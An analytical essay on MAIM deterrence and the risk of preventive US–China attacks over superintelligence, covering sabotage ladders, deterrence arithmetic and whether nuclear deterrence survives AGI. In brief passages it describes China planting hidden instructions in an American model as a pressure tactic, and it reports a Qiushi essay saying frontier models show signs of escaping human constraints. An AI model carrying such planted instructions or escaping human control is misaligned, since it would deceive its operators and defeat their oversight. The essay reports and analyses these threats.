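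This is partly a description of the world as it already is. AI development depends on a few huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips, so great powers can already damage one another's projects and have a motive to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend that governments organise these threats into a ladder with recognisable steps:

1. Spies find out how far the rival's project has got.
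2. Agents or hackers covertly degrade its training runs.
3. The state attacks the data centres openly with cyberweapons.
4. It carries out kinetic strikes on the data centres or their power supply.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would start with mild measures and give its rival a chance to back down before each further step. It would also learn whether the mild measures were enough.

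The idea of bombing data centres to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted states to agree on a moratorium first and then use force against anyone who broke it. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, with or without a treaty.

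Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond, so that nobody mistook a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would open their projects to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that could check what a data centre was doing without revealing its secrets. They would also avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing to race.

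Each state would therefore have to leave its own programme open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), points out that a supporter of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security lets rivals monitor the work and makes cyberattacks more effective, so they have less need of missiles. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy also involves keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and others may be able to exploit the same security gaps as Chinese intelligence.

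### Prevention instead of punishment

In the Cold War, either superpower could have destroyed the other's cities, but it would have lost its own in return. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, the threat to make the forbidden act fail. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, since nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first.

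Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM does not clearly meet any of them. For example, the victim of a nuclear attack would know who had launched it and could be confident of retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage needs neither condition, because a corrupted training run has failed whether or not anyone finds out who corrupted it. They are right about those two conditions, but the list also includes confidence that the attack will work, and a threat to make something fail depends on that more than any other kind of threat does.

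Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions it would be prevention, unless building superintelligence is itself an attack. They argue that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A state that thinks it is only training a model would probably agree, and would feel entitled to retaliate.

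Later events have also weakened the comparison with Iran. The strikes of June 2025 did not settle the dispute, and a much larger war began five months after Hendrycks and Khoja made the comparison.

### How reliable would sabotage have to be?

Rehman and colleagues identified early on that denial has a weakness, because a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad for the state, it may as well try.

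Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, trying to build it uses resources worth 10, and a state that doesn't try gets nothing. If sabotage works with probability s, the expected value of trying is 100(1 − s) − 10, which is positive as long as s is below 90%. The table shows how this threshold changes if the state gets a reward for restraint or if the sabotage comes with wider attacks.

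| Situation | Condition for restraint | Sabotage must work more than |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage alone | 100(1 − s) − 10 < 0 | 90% of the time |
| Restraint earns a deal worth 20 | 100(1 − s) − 10 < 20 | 70% |
| Sabotage comes with wider attacks that cost 50 | 100(1 − s) − 10 − 50s < 0 | 60% |
| Both | 100(1 − s) − 10 − 50s < 20 | 47% |

David Abecassis reached a similar conclusion without numbers in his critique for MIRI. He expects sabotage to delay a programme but not guarantee its failure, and doubts that a delay would deter a state that hopes for permanent security. The deterring state would have to add the threat of wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. The second row of the table suggests a safer way to get part of the same effect, if the two sides can make a deal. Abecassis also allows that cautious leaders might give up at lower odds of failure than such a calculation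 suggests.

Abecassis has practical reasons for doubting that sabotage could do more. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier saved version. Stuxnet damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and operators, so a similar weapon would have more trouble reaching most of them before someone cut the power. Abecassis also cites tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The projects slowed down, but he had not seen an exercise in which sabotage or even kinetic strikes halted them. The sample of games is small, but the results agree with the estimates of what an attack on compute could achieve.

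Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Protecting its data centres would take money and effort away from research, and the state might also choose a less alarming route than letting AI systems do all the research. In the example, if protection raised the cost of the attempt from 10 to 30, sabotage would have to work only 70% of the time. But protection would also make sabotage less likely to work, so it could strengthen or weaken deterrence overall. Their reply is reasonable, but it defends a more modest aim than preventing bids for dominance.

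### Three claims about China and the United States

Delaney restated the descriptive part of the argument in December 2025, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China responds. It then consists of three claims, each of which supposes that the ones before it are true:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will sabotage American AI to avoid this.
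3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney put the chance of the first claim at about 70% and of the other two at about 60% each. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM restrains the United States.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not act effectively | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
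| China acts and the United States carries on | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China acts and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The third outcome is the most dangerous because it would put two nuclear powers in an open-ended conflict over AI. Delaney did not estimate how often that conflict would become a war. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they help identify the claim the argument depends on most.

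### Would China expect to be disempowered?

Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. An American lead of a week would not have this effect, because China would have almost equally good AI. The lead has to become large, but if AI improved too quickly, China might not notice in time, and if it improved too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would give China time to see what was happening.

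China's nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt the threat of sabotage. If Chinese leaders trusted their arsenal, they would have much less reason to attack American data centres. China can protect its nuclear command systems from hacking by cutting them off from outside networks. Even an exotic attack, such as a swarm of tiny drones that blocked missile launchers with small explosions, would probably miss some launchers, and Delaney thinks dozens of warheads might survive. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think a state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence.

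Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. But Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not think a moment of profound disadvantage was approaching. They regarded the competition as gradual and thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

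These views could change quickly, and the cryptography discoveries announced in December 2026 might help change them. Delaney's 70% is a forecast for when AI is more powerful, so the evidence from 2026 does not refute it. But if the right figure were 40%, the chance that MAIM restrains the United States would fall from 25% to 14%.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government would need to be very confident of the danger before it reacted. That is true of a missile strike, but a moderate suspicion might be enough for covert sabotage, because a mistake would have much milder consequences for the attacker.

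### Would China act?

According to Delaney, China could launch cyberattacks or hire criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections. It could also escalate to assassinating leading researchers, launching missile strikes, or setting off a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy electronics across much of the country. He considers the second claim true only if these actions delay American AI by at least six months. Hired criminals cutting cables could hardly cause such a delay, so China might have to use methods it would be much more reluctant to try.

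The argument that China would act depends on the commitment problem, which is that nobody could enforce an American promise to leave the Chinese government in place. Delaney considers whether the United States could get around this by training its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. But China would have to trust that the training worked, and American leaders might not want to bind themselves so tightly. The United States might also choose not to use its advantage because a confrontation would be damaging, but China could not count on that either.

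A Chinese threat of sabotage might not deter the United States, mainly because the United States could threaten China in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja mention similar American warnings to show that vague threats can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But if vague nuclear threats protect the power grid, they may also protect data centres, which supports Wildeford and Delaney's objection.

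Critics also doubt that a government would fire missiles at a rival's data centres to stop it training an AI model, since states regard the training as legitimate and such an attack as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The Iranian and Ukrainian attacks of 2026 partly support this reply by showing that states at war will bomb data centres, but they don't show that a state would start a war to do so.

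Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing about cyberattacks, because the agencies that prepare them would need little reason to add AI projects to their targets. The threat is therefore most credible for the lowest steps of escalation, which would do the least damage, while a nuclear-armed rival would be least likely to believe threats of the steps that could cause a long delay.

China may also see no need to attack if it can stay close by copying American advances or stealing the models. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it behind even if it had the same models.

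### Where is the line?

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested that sabotage would be justified against, for example, a project to fully automate AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. One difficulty is that outsiders might not be able to detect such a project. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis raises other difficulties that would remain even if they could.

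Fully automated AI research may come very late in AI development. If it soon leads to a decisive advantage, a rival that waits for it before threatening sabotage has little time to respond. An earlier threshold would be hard to set because AI abilities improve together. A company that only wants a better programming assistant will also get a better AI researcher. Developers also cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it better tools.

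The leader could also advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a crisis, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A company might let AI do 50% of its research, then 60%, then 70%, and a rival that tolerated each increase would have no obvious point at which to object.

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line, just as courts enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable" without saying exactly what that means. Delaney adds that NATO has never published exactly what would get a Russian aircraft shot down, yet the possibility makes Russia more careful. Governments could clarify what they mean in regular talks, and a minor act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

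These examples support ambiguity only where the two sides already share a rough idea of what is forbidden. Both sides would recognize a foreign bomber over a NATO city as a threat. But American companies regard automating their research as normal business and do it openly. A cyberattack that China intended as a warning might therefore look to Americans like unprovoked aggression, or like ordinary crime if China hid its role.

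Abecassis would prefer an earlier line that is easier to observe, such as making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in one place. States would then be deterring advanced AI development in general, and would have to give up or postpone many of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the line may have to move if automated research proves too close to superintelligence. They think the inspections they recommend would help states enforce an earlier line.

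But Abecassis considers that answer circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet it needs inspections to know when the threat applies. It could instead threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or sites unrelated to AI, but the other side would treat that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to develop anyway, because both sides would prefer some visibility to an all-out race. That could work if the two governments wanted an agreement and lacked only a way to enforce it, but it would not help if one of them thought it was winning.

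### Would the United States back down?

Delaney thinks a Chinese threat of sabotage would probably deter the United States, because most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. The United States could achieve most of its aims in a world where China remains a great power. It could also slow down without appearing to give in, by saying it was worried about the safety of its own AI. And if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own programme in return.

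American leaders might still refuse. They might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" and done nothing. They might also fear that a settlement would look weak, or expect to keep training AI in underground data centres or across many sites. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could openly reject MAIM, threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and make its progress as hard to judge as possible. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

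China could put pressure on the United States with few resources by planting hidden instructions in an American model, or simply by claiming to have done so. If American commanders could not be sure the claim was false, they might hesitate to use the model for anything important. A false claim would require no access to the model, but it would work only if earlier Chinese operations had made it plausible.

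American behaviour would depend a good deal on whether China held back too. If China bombed or hacked American data centres while expanding its own, the United States would have strong reason to retaliate. Delaney's 60% figure therefore assumes something close to a negotiated halt, which sabotage prompts but does not secure by itself.

### The temptation to race in secret

Mazarr worries most that MAIM's threat of sabotage would encourage a leading state to hurry and to hide its progress, because a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks may be able to block any attack afterwards. Its rival, knowing this, would have to watch for the smallest sign of a breakthrough and might strike on a false alarm. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

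As with poor visibility, Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself, not on MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, states that feared domination would still be tempted to attack early, but they would have no agreed steps or channels for warnings. They also think hiding would be self-defeating, because a state that protected its data centres and refused inspections after repeated warnings would confirm its rival's suspicions and help the rival justify stronger measures.

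The temptation exists without a doctrine, but a doctrine can strengthen it. A government that announces it will attack certain projects tells its rival which projects to hide. Protection is poor evidence of hostile plans, because data centres need it for ordinary reasons. Since the attacks of 2026, companies in the Gulf and Russia have had good cause to move their equipment somewhere safer, and AI companies must also guard their models against theft. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr all regard such protection as a way to make attacks less tempting, but under MAIM it could look like a provocation.

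Mazarr also doubts that the situation MAIM is designed for will arise. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances that reach some fields years before others, so no state would have a single moment when it could seize control of everything. States would then have less reason to attack, and there would be little need for MAIM. A sharp acceleration in AI progress would strengthen the case for a deterrent, but it would also give states more reason to race in secret. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes Mazarr's gradual path less certain than it seemed when he described it.

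### Should anyone want MAIM to work?

Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the view that they should, since someone could think MAIM likely and still regret it. To judge whether they should, Delaney compares three simplified futures. In the first, sabotage leads to nuclear war. In the second, it forces the United States and China to slow down and negotiate. In the third, China does nothing and the United States reaches superintelligence alone.

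The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse the future would be if China shared control of it. A person might accept some risk of war to get a long pause if they think safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without one, but would not if they think researchers will probably succeed anyway.

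These views lead to opposite advice about data centres. A supporter of MAIM would put them in remote places, leave them somewhat vulnerable and prepare plans for limited sabotage, while an opponent would protect them and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney finds some common ground in research on verification, which any agreement to slow down would need and which would also make a MAIM arrangement less likely to break down.

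### The CNAS report and its headlines

Most of this debate is about China attacking American data centres. In August 2026 Stokes considered the reverse case, in which China seems about to build AGI first. His report examines what the two governments would do if AGI existed or were imminent, but does not predict when it will arrive.

One of its nine recommendations is that officials rehearse imagined crises to learn when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI programme. The possible interventions range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. Stokes wanted officials to work out which sites they would have to hit and with what weapons, and to weigh the risk of a general war. Other recommendations include opening diplomatic channels on AI with China and American allies, tracking progress towards AGI more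 closely, and preparing to copy or steal Chinese AGI technology if China develops it first.

Stokes thus asked the government to study strikes and be ready to consider them if China made a surprise breakthrough, but he did not recommend carrying them out. At an online event a week after publication, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence would justify such measures. The Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post reported this as "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". In *Quick Luddite Notes*, ludditus reposted the headline as a sign that someone wanted to start another war. The headline is close to what Stokes wrote but leaves out the exercise and the condition. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an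 entry in a monitor of AI incidents, went further by presenting his request to study strikes as a proposal to carry them out.

The Hong Kong coverage is the clearest Chinese reaction so far, and it focused on the danger of strikes. The newspaper quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who said they would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres over what they might do. The newspaper's choice of headline and critic is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks.

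Stokes gave similar warnings. He wrote that the race towards AGI could increase the risk of military conflict or disaster, and he acknowledged that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China had never crossed. His analysis also weakens the case for an early strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If that takes years, the United States would have time to catch up or respond after China built AGI, and much less reason to start a war beforehand.

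The episode illustrates how hard it could be under MAIM for governments to tell a rival's contingency plan from a warning, and a warning from a decision to attack. Within about a week, a recommendation to hold an exercise was being misread as a proposal for air strikes, even though the report was public and its author could explain it. Secret plans would be easier to misread. Stokes and Remler (2026) had urged the United States in May to talk to China about military AI, partly to lower the risk of a conflict. Later that month, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, which would at least let each side ask what the other meant.

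## How likely is a preventive attack over AI, and who would launch it?

A preventive war over AI is unlikely, mainly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is more likely, since it costs less and a government can deny it. In 2025 Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which fear over AGI might lead to war, and concluded that the probability was low. They also found that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

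The comparison is surprising because most of the argument about MAIM concerns an attack on the leader by a state that is behind, usually China. But a state with an AGI monopoly is in decline once a rival is about to catch up, and Copeland's theory treats a strong state in decline as the most dangerous kind. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the paper, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, a wider category than war.

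The framework behind these findings has four variables: the shift in power a state expects, how well preventive action would work, what the state would lose by taking it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Clark reports that conflict here includes both fighting and a rival using its new strength to make excessive demands.

### What shift do leaders expect?

According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to develop AGI to keep its advantages. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

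American leaders often talk as if the AI race will have a single winner. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there. In July 2026 Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said China was three to five months behind, which he called "not very long, in my judgment", according to Defense One (2026). He worried about the damage that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, could do in the wrong hands.

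These statements show that American politicians think there is something to win, but not that they expect a permanent advantage. McCaul's remark suggests a temporary one, because a lead of a few months could soon disappear. An AGI monopoly might also look temporary to the state that held it.

Chinese leaders seem to expect less from AGI. Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS found that it was not yet Beijing's guiding aim. Delaney expects Chinese beliefs to follow the facts fairly closely, because China is good at espionage and American security probably can't keep it out. But if Chinese sceptics are wrong about language models, China may be working on other designs when the Americans succeed, and its leaders would recognise the danger late.

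In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. So at least some people in the party take the possibility of very fast progress seriously. But China's own AI could also escape human control, so this fear is a better reason to limit AI everywhere than to attack American data centres.

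Chinese officials may also mistake a private company's abilities for the US government's. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's. A commercial announcement could therefore change what Beijing expects from Washington, even if the US government had nothing to do with it.

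The technical evidence from late 2026 could support either a reassuring or an alarming forecast. In November, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the company's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a faster fall means faster improvement. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

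METR and Google DeepMind could both be right, because they measured different things at different companies. But at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. That makes the October report less reassuring. A careful Chinese analyst could forecast either a steady race or a compounding American lead from this evidence.

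The gap in compute is easier to see. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between the countries, but the result is consistent with the earlier estimate that China has about 14% of the world's compute.

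This gap gives Chinese leaders a reason to expect a lasting American lead, which strengthens their motive for preventive action. It also weakens American leaders' motive, because it gives them a reason to think that China could not quickly end an American monopoly. The second effect is less certain, because Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite the shortage.

### How beliefs affected choices in an exercise

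RAND has used an exercise called Two Moonshots to try to find out how people would react if AGI seemed close. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise, in which participants advised an American president. They received intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

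Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. They disagreed about what the United States would lose if China got there first, and wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the first state's advantage would last. Those who expected a large advantage were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China, and favoured a faster response that would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

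The result only weakly supports the first variable in Burdette and Demelash's framework. All six runs used the same crisis, and the designers had decided in advance that China was making a dash for AGI. The participants faced no real nuclear risk and no Chinese government that could respond to them. The key takeaways don't include a count of how many participants favoured force. Girven, writing about RAND's exercises, says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction. The exercises are more useful for learning what officials would want to know than for estimating how often officials would attack.

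The tabletop games that Abecassis cited, in which players often chose sabotage, have much the same weakness. Players risk nothing by sabotaging an imaginary data centre, so the games probably exaggerate how readily a government would sabotage a real one.

### Would an attack work?

Estimates of lost compute suggest that an attack would probably delay a large AI programme by no more than a few years. The value of that delay depends on who gains the time.

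Suppose the United States has AGI and China is four months behind. If an American attack set China back by a year, the United States would keep its monopoly on AGI for 16 months instead of four. Now suppose neither country has AGI and China is still four months behind. If a Chinese attack set the United States back by a year, China would be eight months ahead. Both attackers gain 12 months, but the United States would already have AGI to use in that time, while China would be betting that it could build it. If AGI sped up American research, the extra months would be even more valuable to the United States.

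The United States would also have the easier military task, but fighting for a monopoly would only be worthwhile if force could preserve it. If China had already stolen the model, bombing its data centres would limit how many copies it could run but would not restore the US monopoly.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive AGI?

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If he is right, AGI will shift power less than many people expect, and a war to stop it would be as destructive as it would be today. Both would make a preventive war less likely.

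Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its vastly greater strength, has not been able to make the Kim government stop its weapons programme.

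He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the winner. An intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A state that grew enormously rich through AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

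To change this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. The table shows how difficult this would be, assuming that every target has the same chance of being destroyed and that failures are independent.

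| Chance of destroying each target | At least one of 100 survives | At least one of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 3% |

In practice, many failures would have the same cause, such as a type of decoy that fooled the targeting software. Complete success would then be more likely than in the table, but a failure would leave many weapons intact. Fearon's main point is that the attacker could not know its chances of success. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody can test such an attack beforehand.

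A missile defence would not be enough either, because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A worried state could hide weapons on the seabed, or smuggle small ones into its rival's territory in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A cyberattack on a rival's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, and states can isolate those systems more thoroughly than they do now.

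Fearon also objects to arguments that give AGI any ability the laws of physics allow. He argues that anyone who believed them should want to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once, because no government could be trusted with such powers. Some limits should apply even to a superintelligence. It could not predict the direction of an attack if a general had chosen it by tossing a coin in private. It might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories to produce it and reorganise the armed forces to use it.

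He concludes that neither sudden wonder weapons nor a change in the balance of power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a first strike. His one exception is effective mind control aimed at particular people, if one side got it first. He is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction and undermine societies with propaganda.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give viruses before modern medicine as an example. People who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it is weak grounds for starting a nuclear war, because a government can't use it to tell whether the danger is large or when it will arrive.

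Karl Mueller's objection, in the same volume as Fearon, matters more for the probability of war. He argues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so they might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Brundage likewise warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

Fearon's examples suggest a less drastic response to that fear, which is to hide more weapons, build decoys and isolate the command systems. These measures take time, so a government that expected to lose its deterrent in six months might not be able to complete them. One that expected to lose it in ten years would almost certainly choose them over war. Fearon accepts that AGI could be more destabilising if it arrived sooner, because governments would be more likely to panic.

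Nuclear weapons also protect a state better against invasion than against the subversion that Fearon expects AGI to make easier. A government that feared losing power at home might see such subversion as a threat to its existence. Chinese leaders could fully trust their arsenal to deter an invasion and still feel threatened by an American lead in AI. That would give them a motive to sabotage American AI, but a nuclear war would hardly make their rule safer.

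### Does conflict seem inevitable?

A government is more willing to start a destructive war if it expects to fight one later anyway. In the earlier bargaining example, a state facing a very large shift in power would accept war losses of up to 5, where one period's prize is worth 1, so it would reject a war with losses of 10. But suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that it will have to fight an equally destructive war later. Waiting then carries an expected loss of about 6, so starting the war now adds only about 4, which is below the state's limit of 5.

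This rough arithmetic ignores discounting and the chance that the state would do worse in the later war, but it still shows why believing that conflict is inevitable is dangerous. That belief can also be wrong. In 1954 an American study group suggested considering a deliberate war against the Soviet Union, but the two countries never fought one.

Taiwan is the most likely reason for the United States or China to expect war with the other. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to become a war, because of the island's chip factories. Chinese leaders who had already decided to fight for Taiwan would have much less to lose by also attacking American AI. Such an attack would be partly preventive, but the AI race would not be its main cause.

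Trump and Xi's decision in May to keep talking about AI is also evidence that a preventive attack is not inevitable. Rendall and colleagues mention several ways AGI itself could reduce conflict, such as making countries richer, making arms control agreements easier to monitor or helping governments make binding promises. If leaders expected any of this, they would have more reason to wait.

The most dangerous case Burdette and Demelash describe combines all four variables. Leaders might risk a preventive attack if they believed both that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without leading to a general war that might destroy them too. Few governments are likely to believe all of this at once.

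### Is a race enough to cause a war?

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. They reason that if superintelligence is valuable enough to justify a race, a rival would feel threatened enough to consider war.

On their account, a state can avoid a significant risk of great-power conflict only if its rivals don't know how important superintelligence is, if it can keep its work secret, or if its rivals believe they can win. But the case for racing assumes that rivals do know how important superintelligence is. The work is probably too large to keep secret. And rivals will believe they can win only if the race is close, in which case the leader can't be sure of winning either.

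By late 2026, China probably still had reason to think it could win or at least catch up, because its models were only months behind. A compounding American lead would remove that hope. By Katzke and Futerman's argument, the danger of an attack should therefore grow as the leader pulls ahead, so a large lead would not make the leader safe.

Their argument is less convincing as a forecast of war, because a state can know about superintelligence, see a rival building it, expect to lose and still hold back. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state might do so because superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, which policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss as science fiction. They add that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and that strikes on its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either country going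 to war over what looks like harmless activity.

The disagreement is partly about what leaders believe. Katzke and Futerman assume leaders who already believe in superintelligence strongly enough to race for it, while Rendall and colleagues describe leaders who mostly do not. Events could move real governments from one group to the other. The cryptography discoveries announced in December 2026, for example, make it harder to dismiss the strategic importance of AI as science fiction.

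Rendall and colleagues also make an exception for a visible intelligence explosion. They think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. The exception is reasonable, but outsiders could miss a real explosion or react to a false one.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and timing of the danger remain unclear. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how risky the action is. An official who is 20% sure of a threat might approve a cyberattack but not a missile strike on a nuclear power.

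War could also come from a mistake about the current balance of power. Rendall and colleagues point out that rivals can count aircraft and missiles much more easily than they can measure AI. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems, and both might expect to win. The AI race would have made such a war more likely, even though the war would not be preventive.

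### Who would attack first?

The table uses the evidence above to compare three kinds of preventive attack for the United States and China on the first three variables. The fourth variable, whether conflict seems inevitable, depends mostly on Taiwan for all three kinds of attack.

| | US protects an AGI monopoly | China tries to prevent a US monopoly | US tries to prevent a Chinese monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
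| Expected shift | Loss of a lead it already has | Large, if Chinese leaders believe in it | Large, but only after a surprise |
| Would force work? | Best chance of the three | Strikes almost infeasible, sabotage possible | Perhaps, with little time to prepare |
| Cost | Risk of nuclear war, unless AGI weakens deterrence | Risk of nuclear war | Risk of nuclear war |

The comparison gives some support to Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies. A state that already had AGI would have seen what it could do, whereas a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly would have to act on a forecast. The monopolist might also think that AGI had made an attack safer, since it could use AGI to find targets, defend its networks and perhaps limit retaliation. Fearon's argument implies that relying on these advantages against a nuclear power would be a mistake, but overconfidence has helped start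 other wars.

The closest precedent suggests restraint, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly. It held back partly because it had too few bombs, a constraint that might have no equivalent in an AGI monopoly. But the case for restraint between the United States and China is stronger today, because China can retaliate with nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union could not at the time.

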